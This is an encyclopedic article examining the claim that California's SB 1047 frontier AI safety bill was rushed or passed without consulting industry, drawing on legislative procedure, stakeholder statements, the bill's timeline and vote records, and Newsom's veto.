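# The claim that California's SB 1047 was rushed through without consultation

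## The bill and how California makes a law

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have made developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

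Some opponents objected to how the legislature handled the bill as well as to its contents. They said it had moved too fast and that nobody had consulted the startups, investors and open-source developers it would affect. Wiener pointed to an outline he had published in September 2023 and to repeated amendments. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know roughly what was in the bill, and how and how quickly California bills normally move through the legislature.

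### What SB 1047 would have required

The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, had the same duties if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the operation thresholds by 2027 and every year after that.

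The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. The protocol had to include tests for "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and disasters of similar gravity. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

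The state's Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million.

### Who stood where

Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as whoever develops a measure and advocates its passage, and this can be a private group. The legislator who introduces a bill is called its author.

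The Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, and a coalition of industry associations had come out against the bill by the time of a hearing on 2 April 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) records their opposition, along with support from a number of technology companies and labour organisations. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, also opposed the bill. The companies that build the largest models were divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

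These groups had different stakes in the bill. Its duties fell on the few companies able to spend $100 million on a training run. Senator Scott Wiener stressed this from the start, and his office promised "no new obligations for startups" in the release that announced the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Most startups used or modified other companies' models, so the bill affected them and their investors only indirectly. Whether Wiener consulted industry therefore depends partly on which of these groups is meant.

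### From introduction to the governor's desk

California's legislature has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, and a bill must pass both. *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*, published by the California Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts the legislature's bills, gives the official outline of the process. A legislator sends an idea to that office, gets back a draft and introduces it as a bill. The bill then has a number, and its text is public.

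Article IV of the state constitution (California State Assembly, *Constitution of the State of California, Article IV*, 2017) bars committees and both houses from hearing or acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-fourths of a house's members vote to lift the bar. The budget bill is exempt. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* calls this month a "public comment period", but the constitution doesn't require anyone to invite comments or answer them. State agencies do have such a duty when they write regulations. According to the California Legislative Counsel, they must generally give public notice, then receive and consider comments. A legislator carrying a bill has no equivalent obligation, so "consultation" on a bill refers more loosely to hearings, lobbying, letters and changes to the text.

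After the wait, a rules committee assigns the bill to one or sometimes two policy committees that specialise in its subject. The first committee must list the bill in the Daily File, the legislature's public agenda, four days before the hearing; later committees have to give only two days' notice. Before each hearing, staff write an analysis explaining how the bill would change the law and typically listing the organisations for and against it. At the hearing, the author presents the bill and others testify. The California State Assembly's *The Life Cycle of Legislation* (2021), an official chart of the process, includes citizens, experts and lobbyists among the witnesses. The committee then votes on whether to pass the bill, with or without amendments.

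These analyses are the best public record of who objected to what, and when. They are also detailed. The one for SB 1047's April hearing runs to 38 pages, and a footnote records that Wiener had agreed to delete two words that a drafting error had left in the definition of a covered model.

A bill that would cost the state money must pass an appropriations committee in each house. If the cost crosses a set threshold, the committee moves the bill to its suspense file, a holding list, and later decides all the bills on the list together. *Frequently Asked Questions about Actions by Appropriations Committees* (Micheli, 2024) lists the thresholds in the year of SB 1047 as $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly. The nonprofit news organisation CalMatters (2025) described the suspense hearings as the legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced", and reported that chairs kill expensive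 proposals with little explanation.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for the 2025-26 session let any interested person testify on a bill before it goes to the suspense file, but limit testimony to the bill's fiscal impact unless a member asks about policy. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules* likewise allow testimony at the first hearing but not when the committee takes the bill up again for a vote. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's suspense file in May 2024, like any other bill over the cost threshold. Critics can fairly call this stage opaque, but it is opaque for hundreds of bills.

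A bill that passes its committees goes to the floor of its first house for a debate and a roll-call vote. Most bills need a simple majority of the full membership, which is 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The second house then repeats the sequence of committees, analyses and floor vote. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first house refuses, three members from each house meet in a conference committee to look for a compromise.

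### The 72-hour rule and the August deadline

California also requires a bill's final wording, including any amendments, to be in print and online for 72 hours before either house can pass it. The California State Assembly's edition of the constitution allows an exception only if the governor states in writing that a declared emergency makes the notice period impossible to keep for that bill, and two-thirds of the house then agree to waive it. Voters added the rule in 2016 by approving Proposition 54. Its backers, whose ballot arguments the California Globe quotes, were worried about "gut-and-amend" bills, in which legislators replace a bill's contents with something new late in the session.

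In an even-numbered year such as 2024, neither house may pass an ordinary bill after 31 August. Under the rule, the final wording of a bill voted on that day must be online by 28 August.

The compulsory pauses (a month at the start, a few days' notice before hearings, and three days before a final vote) add up to weeks rather than months. Seventy-two hours is enough time for a legislator's staff or a trade association's lawyers to read a bill, but not for much else. Breaking the rules would be strong evidence of haste, but a bill can follow every rule and still go through faster than its critics think wise, so compliance is only weak evidence that it wasn't rushed.

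### Intent bills and amendments

Wiener's defence relies on two practices that may seem odd to outsiders. The first is the intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do but leaves out the operative rules. The California State Senate's glossary has no entry for the term, but it does define the similar "spot bill", which makes a trivial change to existing law so that the bill is available for real amendments later. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about ‘Spot Bills’ in the California Legislature*, explains that a spot bill makes no substantive change to the law, whereas an intent bill "merely makes a statement of legislative intent". Both serve as placeholders, and Micheli (2024), in *Can We Call Them Placeholder Bills Instead?*, adds that the statements of intent can be general or quite narrow.

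Legislators often use an intent bill to draw comment before they commit to wording. SB 294, the outline Wiener published in September 2023, was an intent bill. The value of such a bill as consultation depends on how specific it is. Readers can dispute its aims and raise concerns, but they can't yet check whether a definition covers their own product, because the definition may not have been written.

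The other practice, amendment, is routine. According to the California Legislative Counsel's guide, committees may amend a bill several times, and the printer must reissue the text each time a house adopts a change. The bill's author may offer amendments before or during a hearing, a committee may propose its own, and another legislator may try to force "hostile" amendments on an unwilling author. Much of the bargaining over a bill happens through amendments. An opponent names a problem, the author or the committee changes the text, and the opponent may then soften their position.

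An amendment must be relevant to the subject of the bill as introduced. If a bill's author brings the Assembly Committee on Appropriations amendments that make major policy changes, the committee says its chair may send the bill to the Rules Committee for referral to a policy committee. Either house may also send a substantially amended bill back to committee.

A long list of amendments therefore doesn't show by itself whether SB 1047 was rushed. The list could equally mean that the bill's author kept listening or that the bill was half-finished when it was introduced. The content of the changes and who asked for them would help distinguish the two.

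### The veto

After both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it by returning it with objections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before the deadline for bills passed by the end of August. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members), but it did not override this one.

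Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected chiefly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, so even a large model's basic functions would face strict standards. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he did not think this one did. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might well have to act without Congress.

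Newsom did not give haste or a lack of consultation as a reason for his veto. He came closest to mentioning haste when he said that adaptability matters "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy", but "we" there means regulators in general, including himself, and the sentence leads into his complaint about how people use AI systems. He promised to work with the legislature, technology experts, ethicists and academics on what came next, but did not suggest that Wiener had failed to do so. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Axios named the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as one of them.

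Newsom's demand for better evidence amounts to saying that the bill was premature, not that it was rushed, though it is the part of his veto message that opponents could most easily use to support their claim. A legislature can spend two years on a law and still act before the science is ready. Newsom's silence about the process does not prove that he approved of it, because a governor need not list every misgiving. But it does mean that nobody can cite the message as official support for the claim that SB 1047 went through too fast or without consultation.

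Senator Scott Wiener responded the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input during the legislative process, "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

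## What opponents and supporters said about the process

Opponents made three separate complaints about how the legislature handled SB 1047, though they often did not distinguish between them. Some said the bill moved too fast, and some said nobody had asked the people it would affect. Others accepted that Wiener had heard their objections but said he had left the bill much as it was. Newsom did not support these complaints in his veto message, so they rest on what opponents said while the bill was pending.

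Each complaint requires different evidence. The calendar can show how fast the bill moved, but lawmakers can spend a year on a bill without consulting the people it affects. Meetings and letters can show whom Wiener asked. Finding out whether he listened requires comparing what people requested with what he changed. Evidence for one complaint can also weaken another, since a trade association that says lawmakers ignored its testimony admits that it testified.

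### "Fast tracked"

Complaints about speed became loud at the end of April 2024, almost three months after Wiener introduced the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly favoured the bill. In his 2 May post *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, he traced that week's "highly vocal and forceful objections" to a claim that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. He called the claim "disputed and seemingly incorrect" and did not say who had made it.

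One possible source is Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that campaigned against the bill. On 28 April, Chau posted a thread about it on X, and he later added the thread to the reading list in From the New World's *Block SB 1047*. Mowshowitz complained that several prominent people had linked to a thread by Chau. But in the lines Mowshowitz quoted, Chau attacks the bill's contents, for instance by accusing its drafters of singling out "models capable of competing with OpenAI". The lines don't show that he coined the phrase.

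The clearest record of the charge is a denial by Wiener. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated 20 May, said that the bill was not being "fast tracked" but was "proceeding according to the usual deliberative legislative process". Neither Wiener nor Mowshowitz quoted anyone making the charge, so its meaning is uncertain. If it meant that legislative leaders had let the bill skip steps, the record of hearings and votes can refute it. If it meant only that the bill was advancing with little resistance, Wiener's answer doesn't rebut it, because that can happen within the usual process.

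Annie Tsai, a startup executive and investor, complained more fully about the bill's speed in a San Mateo Daily Journal column written after it had passed the Senate. Tsai asked people building AI companies about the bill. Most were "not aware of the bill's existence until last week", and all were "surprised at how quickly the bill is moving forward". Tsai contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which took "three years of stakeholder engagement and collaboration".

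The comparison is imperfect because the EU's act covers far more uses of AI, and the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries had to negotiate it. Tsai's informants were an informal sample of unstated size, but they belonged to the group that critics said the process had missed, and their surprise is some evidence that news of the bill had not reached them.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior minority member of the US House science committee, raised speed more mildly. Lofgren (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 7 August that she rarely gave the state legislature her views and had not expected the bill "to move quickly", but felt obliged to comment now that it had. She mentioned speed to explain why she was writing, and did not list it among the bill's faults. She asked the legislature to "put this bill aside for further study and consideration" because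 the standards and tests the bill relied on did not yet exist, an objection similar to the one Newsom made later.

Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He called Lofgren's remark about speed "somewhat puzzling" and described a "lengthy, deliberate, and thorough process" that had already taken the bill through five committees and a floor vote. He also told her that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

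In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Ben Brooks (2024), head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, wrote that the legislature was "racing to pass" the bill with a week left in the session. He was right about the deadline, but every other bill still awaiting a final vote faced the same one.

### "Blindsided"

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI, complained most forcefully that nobody had asked industry. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, discussed the bill on its podcast with an editor, Derrick Harris. In their 6 June introduction to the episode, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) wrote that the bill "wasn't garnering much attention until it slid through" the Senate by 32 votes to 1.

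In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited transcript the firm published on 19 June, Midha (2024) spoke of "just how blindsided startups, founders, and the investor community feel". He argued that legislators should be "sitting down and soliciting the opinions of their constituents", and that founders were among those constituents for a bill like this one.

Midha's complaint implies that Wiener needed to seek out founders, not just be open to hearing from them. That standard is demanding but reasonable. Midha contrasted large companies, with their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", with small teams that could not cope with complex regulation. Such teams are unlikely to follow bills in Sacramento, so a legislator who publishes a bill and waits for comments will hear mostly from organisations that already employ people to read it.

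The interview offers little evidence for the claim, though. Midha described how people felt but did not say whom Wiener had or hadn't approached. Nearly everything else he said was about the bill's contents, such as its computing threshold and liability rules.

The bill began to draw wide attention about three weeks before the Senate vote, so the statement that it drew little until then is also wrong. Mowshowitz noted in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the San Francisco Chronicle and the Washington Post had both written about the bill early on, but that interest stayed low until objections "exploded across Twitter and Substack", which happened at the end of April. Wiener published an open letter to those critics on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote. By then, a founder who followed AI policy online would almost certainly have seen the argument, though Tsai's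 informants evidently had not.

Midha also urged listeners to phone their Assembly members, because the vote was "less than 90 days away" and "we really don't have much time". In May, Wiener had described almost the same period as "over three more months for discussion, deliberation, feedback, and amendments". Three months is ample time for a lobbyist to propose changes to a definition, but little time for founders who have just heard of a bill to persuade a legislature to drop it.

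### Opponents who objected to the contents

Most of the prominent objections were about what the bill would do. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill focused too heavily on developers' liability and would impede open source, as CalChamber (2024) reported on 3 April. A coalition of trade groups argued that the federal government should handle AI safety, in a letter of 8 May published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). The letter opposed the bill "as amended April 30, 2024", so these groups were responding to a new draft within eight days. Another coalition argued in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that the bill's liability rules were incompatible with how developers had long built and shared open-source software.

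The best-known scientists who opposed the bill made similar points. Fortune (2024) listed Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics. It reported that opponents found the bill's language vague and thought it wrong to regulate models rather than their uses. Ng came close to complaining about the process when he wrote, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, that he was "alarmed at the progress" of the bill. But he was alarmed because a bill he considered harmful to open source was getting closer to becoming law, and presumably not because it was moving quickly.

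Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young startups, also sent a letter opposing the bill. Wiener quoted it at length in his reply of 1 July, and every passage he quoted is about the bill's contents: the penalty for perjury, vague terms, the computing threshold, the shutdown requirement, and the incentive for companies to leave California. Because Wiener chose the quotations, they are weaker evidence than the trade groups' letters. But he also defended his consultation in that reply, so he would have had good reason to respond directly if Y Combinator had accused him of failing to consult.

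Complaints that SB 1047 was rushed or that people were excluded from the process were a minor part of the campaign against the bill, and they came mainly from investors and people close to startups. Opponents who argued only about the bill's contents may still have thought the process was poor. Lobbyists tend to lead with the arguments most likely to change votes, and legislators are unlikely to vote down a bill because founders learned of it late.

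### Heard but not heeded

Some opponents had taken part in the process. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, the group had raised concerns "during legislative hearings and throughout the amendment process". The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, wrote that it had raised concerns publicly in May and that "those concerns remain". Both groups objected that their input had not changed the bill enough.

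*California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an opponent's article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted ten major revisions but concluded that "the core of the bill remains the same". Chau accepted that the August amendments had improved the bill, notably on criminal liability, but wrote in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that "these changes should have come in April". He accused Wiener of deliberately holding them back to change the story around the bill shortly before the final votes. He offered no evidence of that motive, and his complaint was that Wiener moved too slowly.

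Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the law should punish people who misuse AI models and leave the models' developers alone. No amendment could give him that and still leave a bill that regulated developers. Wiener was willing to negotiate over definitions, thresholds and enforcement, but not over the premise that developers of the largest models should test them for catastrophic risks. Critics who rejected that premise could feel, with some justice, that he hadn't listened to their main point, however many other changes he accepted. But their disagreement with him was about policy, and a legislator can consult critics fully and still decide against them.

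### Wiener's case

Wiener made his defence mainly in two open letters on a website devoted to the bill. In the letter of 20 May he said he had published a detailed outline eight months earlier "in order to transparently gather feedback" and had "relied heavily" on academics and on small and large companies. He promised a town hall for the AI community, invited readers to contact his staff, and said he was considering changing the definitions of a covered model and a derivative model (one built by modifying another).

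In the same letter, Wiener wrote that he had met many people from the open-source community, startups and academia "since the uptick of attention online". He did not say these were his first meetings with such people, but at least some of his outreach to them evidently followed the outcry. That fits a moderate version of Midha's complaint, that Wiener consulted some of the industry early on but reached many founders and open-source developers only after they protested. Wiener also accepted that some critics had "good faith concerns" about burdens on small developers and academic researchers.

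In a sharper second letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two firms on 1 July that the bill was "the product of hundreds of conversations" with supporters and critics, including startup founders, large companies, academics and open-source advocates. He said he had approached Y Combinator in 2023, and that a16z's engagement "began later in the legislative process". He added that he was still waiting for either firm to send a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

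If the figure of hundreds is roughly right, it is unfair to say that Wiener ignored the industry. But he gave no list or dates, and hundreds of conversations could still miss most of California's founders. His remark about a16z also does not make clear who contacted whom first. His complaint about missing proposals is fair to firms that said they wanted better rules, but less fair to people who thought the whole approach was mistaken. Wiener seemed to recognise the second group on the Lawfare podcast, where he said some opponents had a "get off my lawn" attitude and wanted no AI regulation at all.

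Other supporters repeated his account. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, says that Wiener's bill was extensively revised "through consultations with pretty much every faction of the AI community".

### Andreessen Horowitz replies

Wiener's letter of 1 July gave a16z a clear opportunity to dispute his account of the process. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent a 14-page reply on 2 August addressing Wiener's claims one by one. In it, a16z (2024) did not allege that the bill had moved too fast or that Wiener had failed to consult.

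Ramaswamy argued first that the bill was unconstitutional. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states outweighs its local benefits. He called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil", because existing law already banned building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. He also argued that the bill reached beyond California's borders because nothing in its text limited it to developers who did business in the state, though Wiener had said it was limited to them.

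The rest of the letter disputed Wiener's assurance that startups had nothing to fear. In the version then before the Assembly, a company that fine-tuned a covered model fell under the bill once it used 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. A later version added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. Ramaswamy counted at least three existing models trained with more computing power than that number of operations, and expected growth in computing power to bring many startups under the bill. This argument helps explain why a16z thought founders had a right to be consulted, while Wiener thought the bill would not affect them.

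On process, Ramaswamy only asked Wiener to "take into account the substantive concerns" of entrepreneurs, experts and academics before proceeding, and to "come to the table with an open mind". Those are requests to heed objections that Wiener already knew about. Ramaswamy did not repeat Midha's word "blindsided", and he did not dispute the hundreds of conversations or the statement that a16z had joined the debate late. His silence doesn't amount to agreement, since a lawyer preparing a court challenge has little use for a complaint about manners, but he did challenge Wiener on many smaller points.

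## Was the bill rushed? The timeline from September 2023 to August 2024

SB 1047 passed both houses 204 days after it was introduced and 351 days after Wiener published an outline of it in September 2023. Counting from the outline is fair only if readers could have learned from it what the bill would propose.

### SB 294, the September outline

SB 294 was a housing bill before it became an AI bill. An earlier version in CalMatters' *SB 294* dealt with how much floor space cities had to allow on a plot. On 13 September 2023 the Senate suspended its rules and Wiener replaced the housing text with an outline of an AI law. The legislature finished its work for the year the next day, according to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*. LegiScan's *CA SB294* shows that the bill then went to the Senate Rules Committee and stayed there until 3 January, when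 Wiener replaced the AI text with a proposal on health insurance. No committee held a hearing on the AI outline.

Senator Scott Wiener used a gut-and-amend of SB 294 in September 2023 to publish a proposal, not to pass it. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, called SB 294 an intent bill that was "ineligible to move through the typical legislative process" so late in the year. Wiener said he would collect feedback during the autumn and introduce a full policy in January, which he did about a month late.

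The full outline appears, struck through, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 294* (2024). The outline proposed that developers of the most advanced models disclose their models' risks, what tests they ran and how often, and the safeguards they would add if the risks grew. A reviewing body could audit any developer whose analysis it found unsatisfactory. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable for any resulting harm. Cloud computing companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

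### What was new in February

TIME put the outline at less than three pages. The text that went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in February ran to 19.

| Subject | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a level of computing power to be set later | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or of similar capability |
| Testing | Disclose risks, tests and safeguards | Certify before training that the model will lack hazardous capabilities, or follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training |
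| Bans | None stated | No training or release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely |
| Oversight | A new or existing agency | A Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, funded by fees |
| Enforcement | Liability, on terms to be set later | Lawsuits by the Attorney General; penalties of up to 10 percent of development costs, or 30 percent for repeat violations; certification under penalty of perjury |
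| Cloud companies | Identity checks on customers | Identity checks, plus records of payment details and internet addresses, kept for seven years |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | CalCompute |
| Pricing | Not mentioned | Public price lists for access to models and computing clusters |

In his open letter of May 2024, Wiener called SB 294 a "detailed outline". The bill already covered most of SB 1047's main subjects, but "detailed" is an overstatement. TIME called it "light on details" on the day it appeared, and Wiener told the magazine that legislators still had to settle the computing threshold and whether companies or individual staff would be liable. A month later, the law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that Wiener had not proposed a definition of the "frontier" models the bill was meant to regulate.

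The Frontier Model Division was new in name and design, but Government Technology's *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI* had reported in 2023 that the state might set up an agency to regulate AI or give the job to an existing one. The outline gave no indication of the perjury penalty or the shutdown requirement. The ban on training was a larger change. SB 294 relied mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have stopped a company from starting to train a model it could not show to be safe enough.

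How much notice opponents had therefore depends on what they objected to. The outline suggested that liability could fall on companies that "foreseeably made powerful AI systems available" to malicious users without proper safeguards. Anyone who thought, as Midha did, that the law should punish only the misuse of a model could have said so in September. Y Combinator complained about perjury, the shutdown requirement and the computing threshold. Nobody outside Wiener's circle could have read those provisions before February, so the fair starting date for such critics is 7 February.

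### The calendar

The dates and votes below come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *Votes* gives the same committee tallies up to July and is the source for the 6 May vote.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | – |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
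| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee moves it to the suspense file | 7–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 7 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee moves it to the suspense file | – |
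| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence | 30–9 |

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions, dated 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April, 16 May, 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

The official roll call of the Assembly vote, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists by name 48 members in favour and 16 against. Other published counts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave 41–9 in a photo caption and 41–16 in the article. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

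The counts were most likely taken at different times of day. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, and members who miss the roll call can add their votes later the same day if this doesn't change the result. The press counts total 50 and 57 votes, and the two later counts, from Wiener's office and the Journal, both total 64, which is consistent with votes being added during the day. Wiener's office and the Journal disagree on how one vote was cast. The Journal records members switching their votes on two other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so the office may have miscounted. The early tally would also explain why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill "squeaked by".

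A smaller discrepancy concerns the Senate's concurrence vote, which Senator Scott Wiener's office reported as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The action history lists it as 30–9, perhaps also because of a late vote.

### How fast that was

SB 1047 comfortably exceeded the legal minimum waiting periods. The constitution barred the legislature from acting on it before 9 March, and the first committee hearing came 24 days after that, or 55 days after introduction. The final wording had been online for six days when the Assembly voted, twice as long as the 72-hour rule requires. The bill went through three committees in each house, and FastDemocracy's history shows no suspension of the rules, so it was not "fast tracked" in the sense of skipping steps.

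The bill also moved about as slowly as the legislative calendar allowed. It was introduced on 7 February 2024 and passed 204 days later, two days before the 31 August deadline. To take more time, Wiener would have had to start earlier or give up on 2024 and try again in the next session.

The usual example of a bill that California did rush is AB 375, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November ballot, and offered to withdraw it if the state enacted a law by the withdrawal deadline of 28 June. Legislators put the privacy text into an existing bill on 21 June, and seven days later both houses passed it and Governor Jerry Brown signed it. By the end of August the legislature had passed a second bill to correct and clarify the first.

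SB 1047 took almost eight times as long to reach its first hearing as AB 375 took to become law. The difference is a little smaller if earlier texts count, because Mactaggart's ballot measure had been public since the previous autumn, much as SB 294 had been before SB 1047. SB 1047's timeline doesn't resemble this example of the California legislature skipping deliberation, although AB 375 is an extreme case.

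### Where the critics have a point

The claim that the bill was rushed is stronger for some parts of the timeline than for the whole. When the online outcry began at the end of April, both Senate policy committees had already approved the bill with no votes against it. A founder who first heard of it then had missed every Senate hearing on what the bill would do. The Appropriations Committee took testimony on costs, and the floor vote came three weeks after the outcry began and 104 days after the bill was introduced, with seven senators not voting.

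There was earlier notice of the bill. The law firm DLA Piper published an alert, *California’s SB-1047* (2024), 13 days after the bill's introduction, and Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* included an interview with Wiener about it. On 14 March, POLITICO's subscription service published *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* by the reporter Eric He (2024), which went through the bill section by section and gave the date of the first hearing. By then the Chamber of Progress had condemned the bill, and TechNet, another technology trade group, had said it looked forward to reviewing it. Small startups, though, were unlikely to see such notices.

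Latecomers could still be heard in the Assembly, which held its two policy hearings about seven and nine weeks after the outcry began. The votes suggest that the extra time mattered. From April to July, across five committees and a floor vote, only two legislators voted against the bill. In August, three members of the Assembly Appropriations Committee opposed it, followed by 16 members of the full Assembly and nine senators, up from one senator in May. Midha and Harris's complaint that the bill "slid through" the Senate is a reasonable description of the spring. By the end of August, opponents had had time to organise, and a majority of legislators still supported the bill.

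Another fair complaint is that the largest rewrite of the bill came out of the suspense file, the least open stage of the process. The appropriations committees released the bill from it on 16 May and again on 15 August, each time with amendments.

Frequent revisions also made the bill hard to track. Between 20 March and 3 July, a new version appeared every 15 days on average. Committees often voted on changes before the revised bill was in print. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing of 18 June, dealt with the bill "as proposed to be amended", and the new version came out two days after the vote. In August, the revised text came out four days after the vote.

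The August rewrite is the critics' strongest example. The version of 19 August dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, but it also moved the start of compulsory outside audits from 2028 to 2026, as the marked-up summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. The Assembly voted nine days later, after another version on 22 August. Legislative staff published floor analyses on 21 and 23 August, so members had some help with the new text, but no policy committee held a hearing on it. The Senate, which had last voted on the bill five versions earlier, could only accept or reject the Assembly's changes as a whole.

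Short notice does less harm when a change removes a duty, as much of the rewrite did. Bringing the audits forward by two years, however, was a change that developers and auditors would want time to examine. Either house could have sent the bill back to a policy committee to examine it, but with the session ending on 31 August, that would probably have killed the bill for the year.

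## Was industry consulted? Who was heard and what changed

Wiener worked with AI safety groups from the start. Trade associations had sent written objections by April 2024, startups and open-source developers mostly spoke up in May and June, and Anthropic set out its detailed demands in July.

### Before the bill was introduced

The three sponsors had the most influence on the first draft. PetaPixel's *Controversial California Senate Bill Aims to Curtail AI’s Greatest Dangers* (2024) reports that Wiener wrote the bill with input from the Center for AI Safety. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credited the sponsors with many of its specifics and said CalCompute came from Economic Security California Action. Sponsors routinely help write California bills, so this was not improper, but it meant that people already worried about catastrophic risk had shaped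 the text before its critics saw it.

In its September 2023 announcement of SB 294, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, "was consulted in the development of the bill". Wiener said in the announcement that he had also consulted experts "in industry and academia", but it named no AI company among them. It quoted one investor, Roy Bahat of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, who had welcomed the proposal in a tweet.

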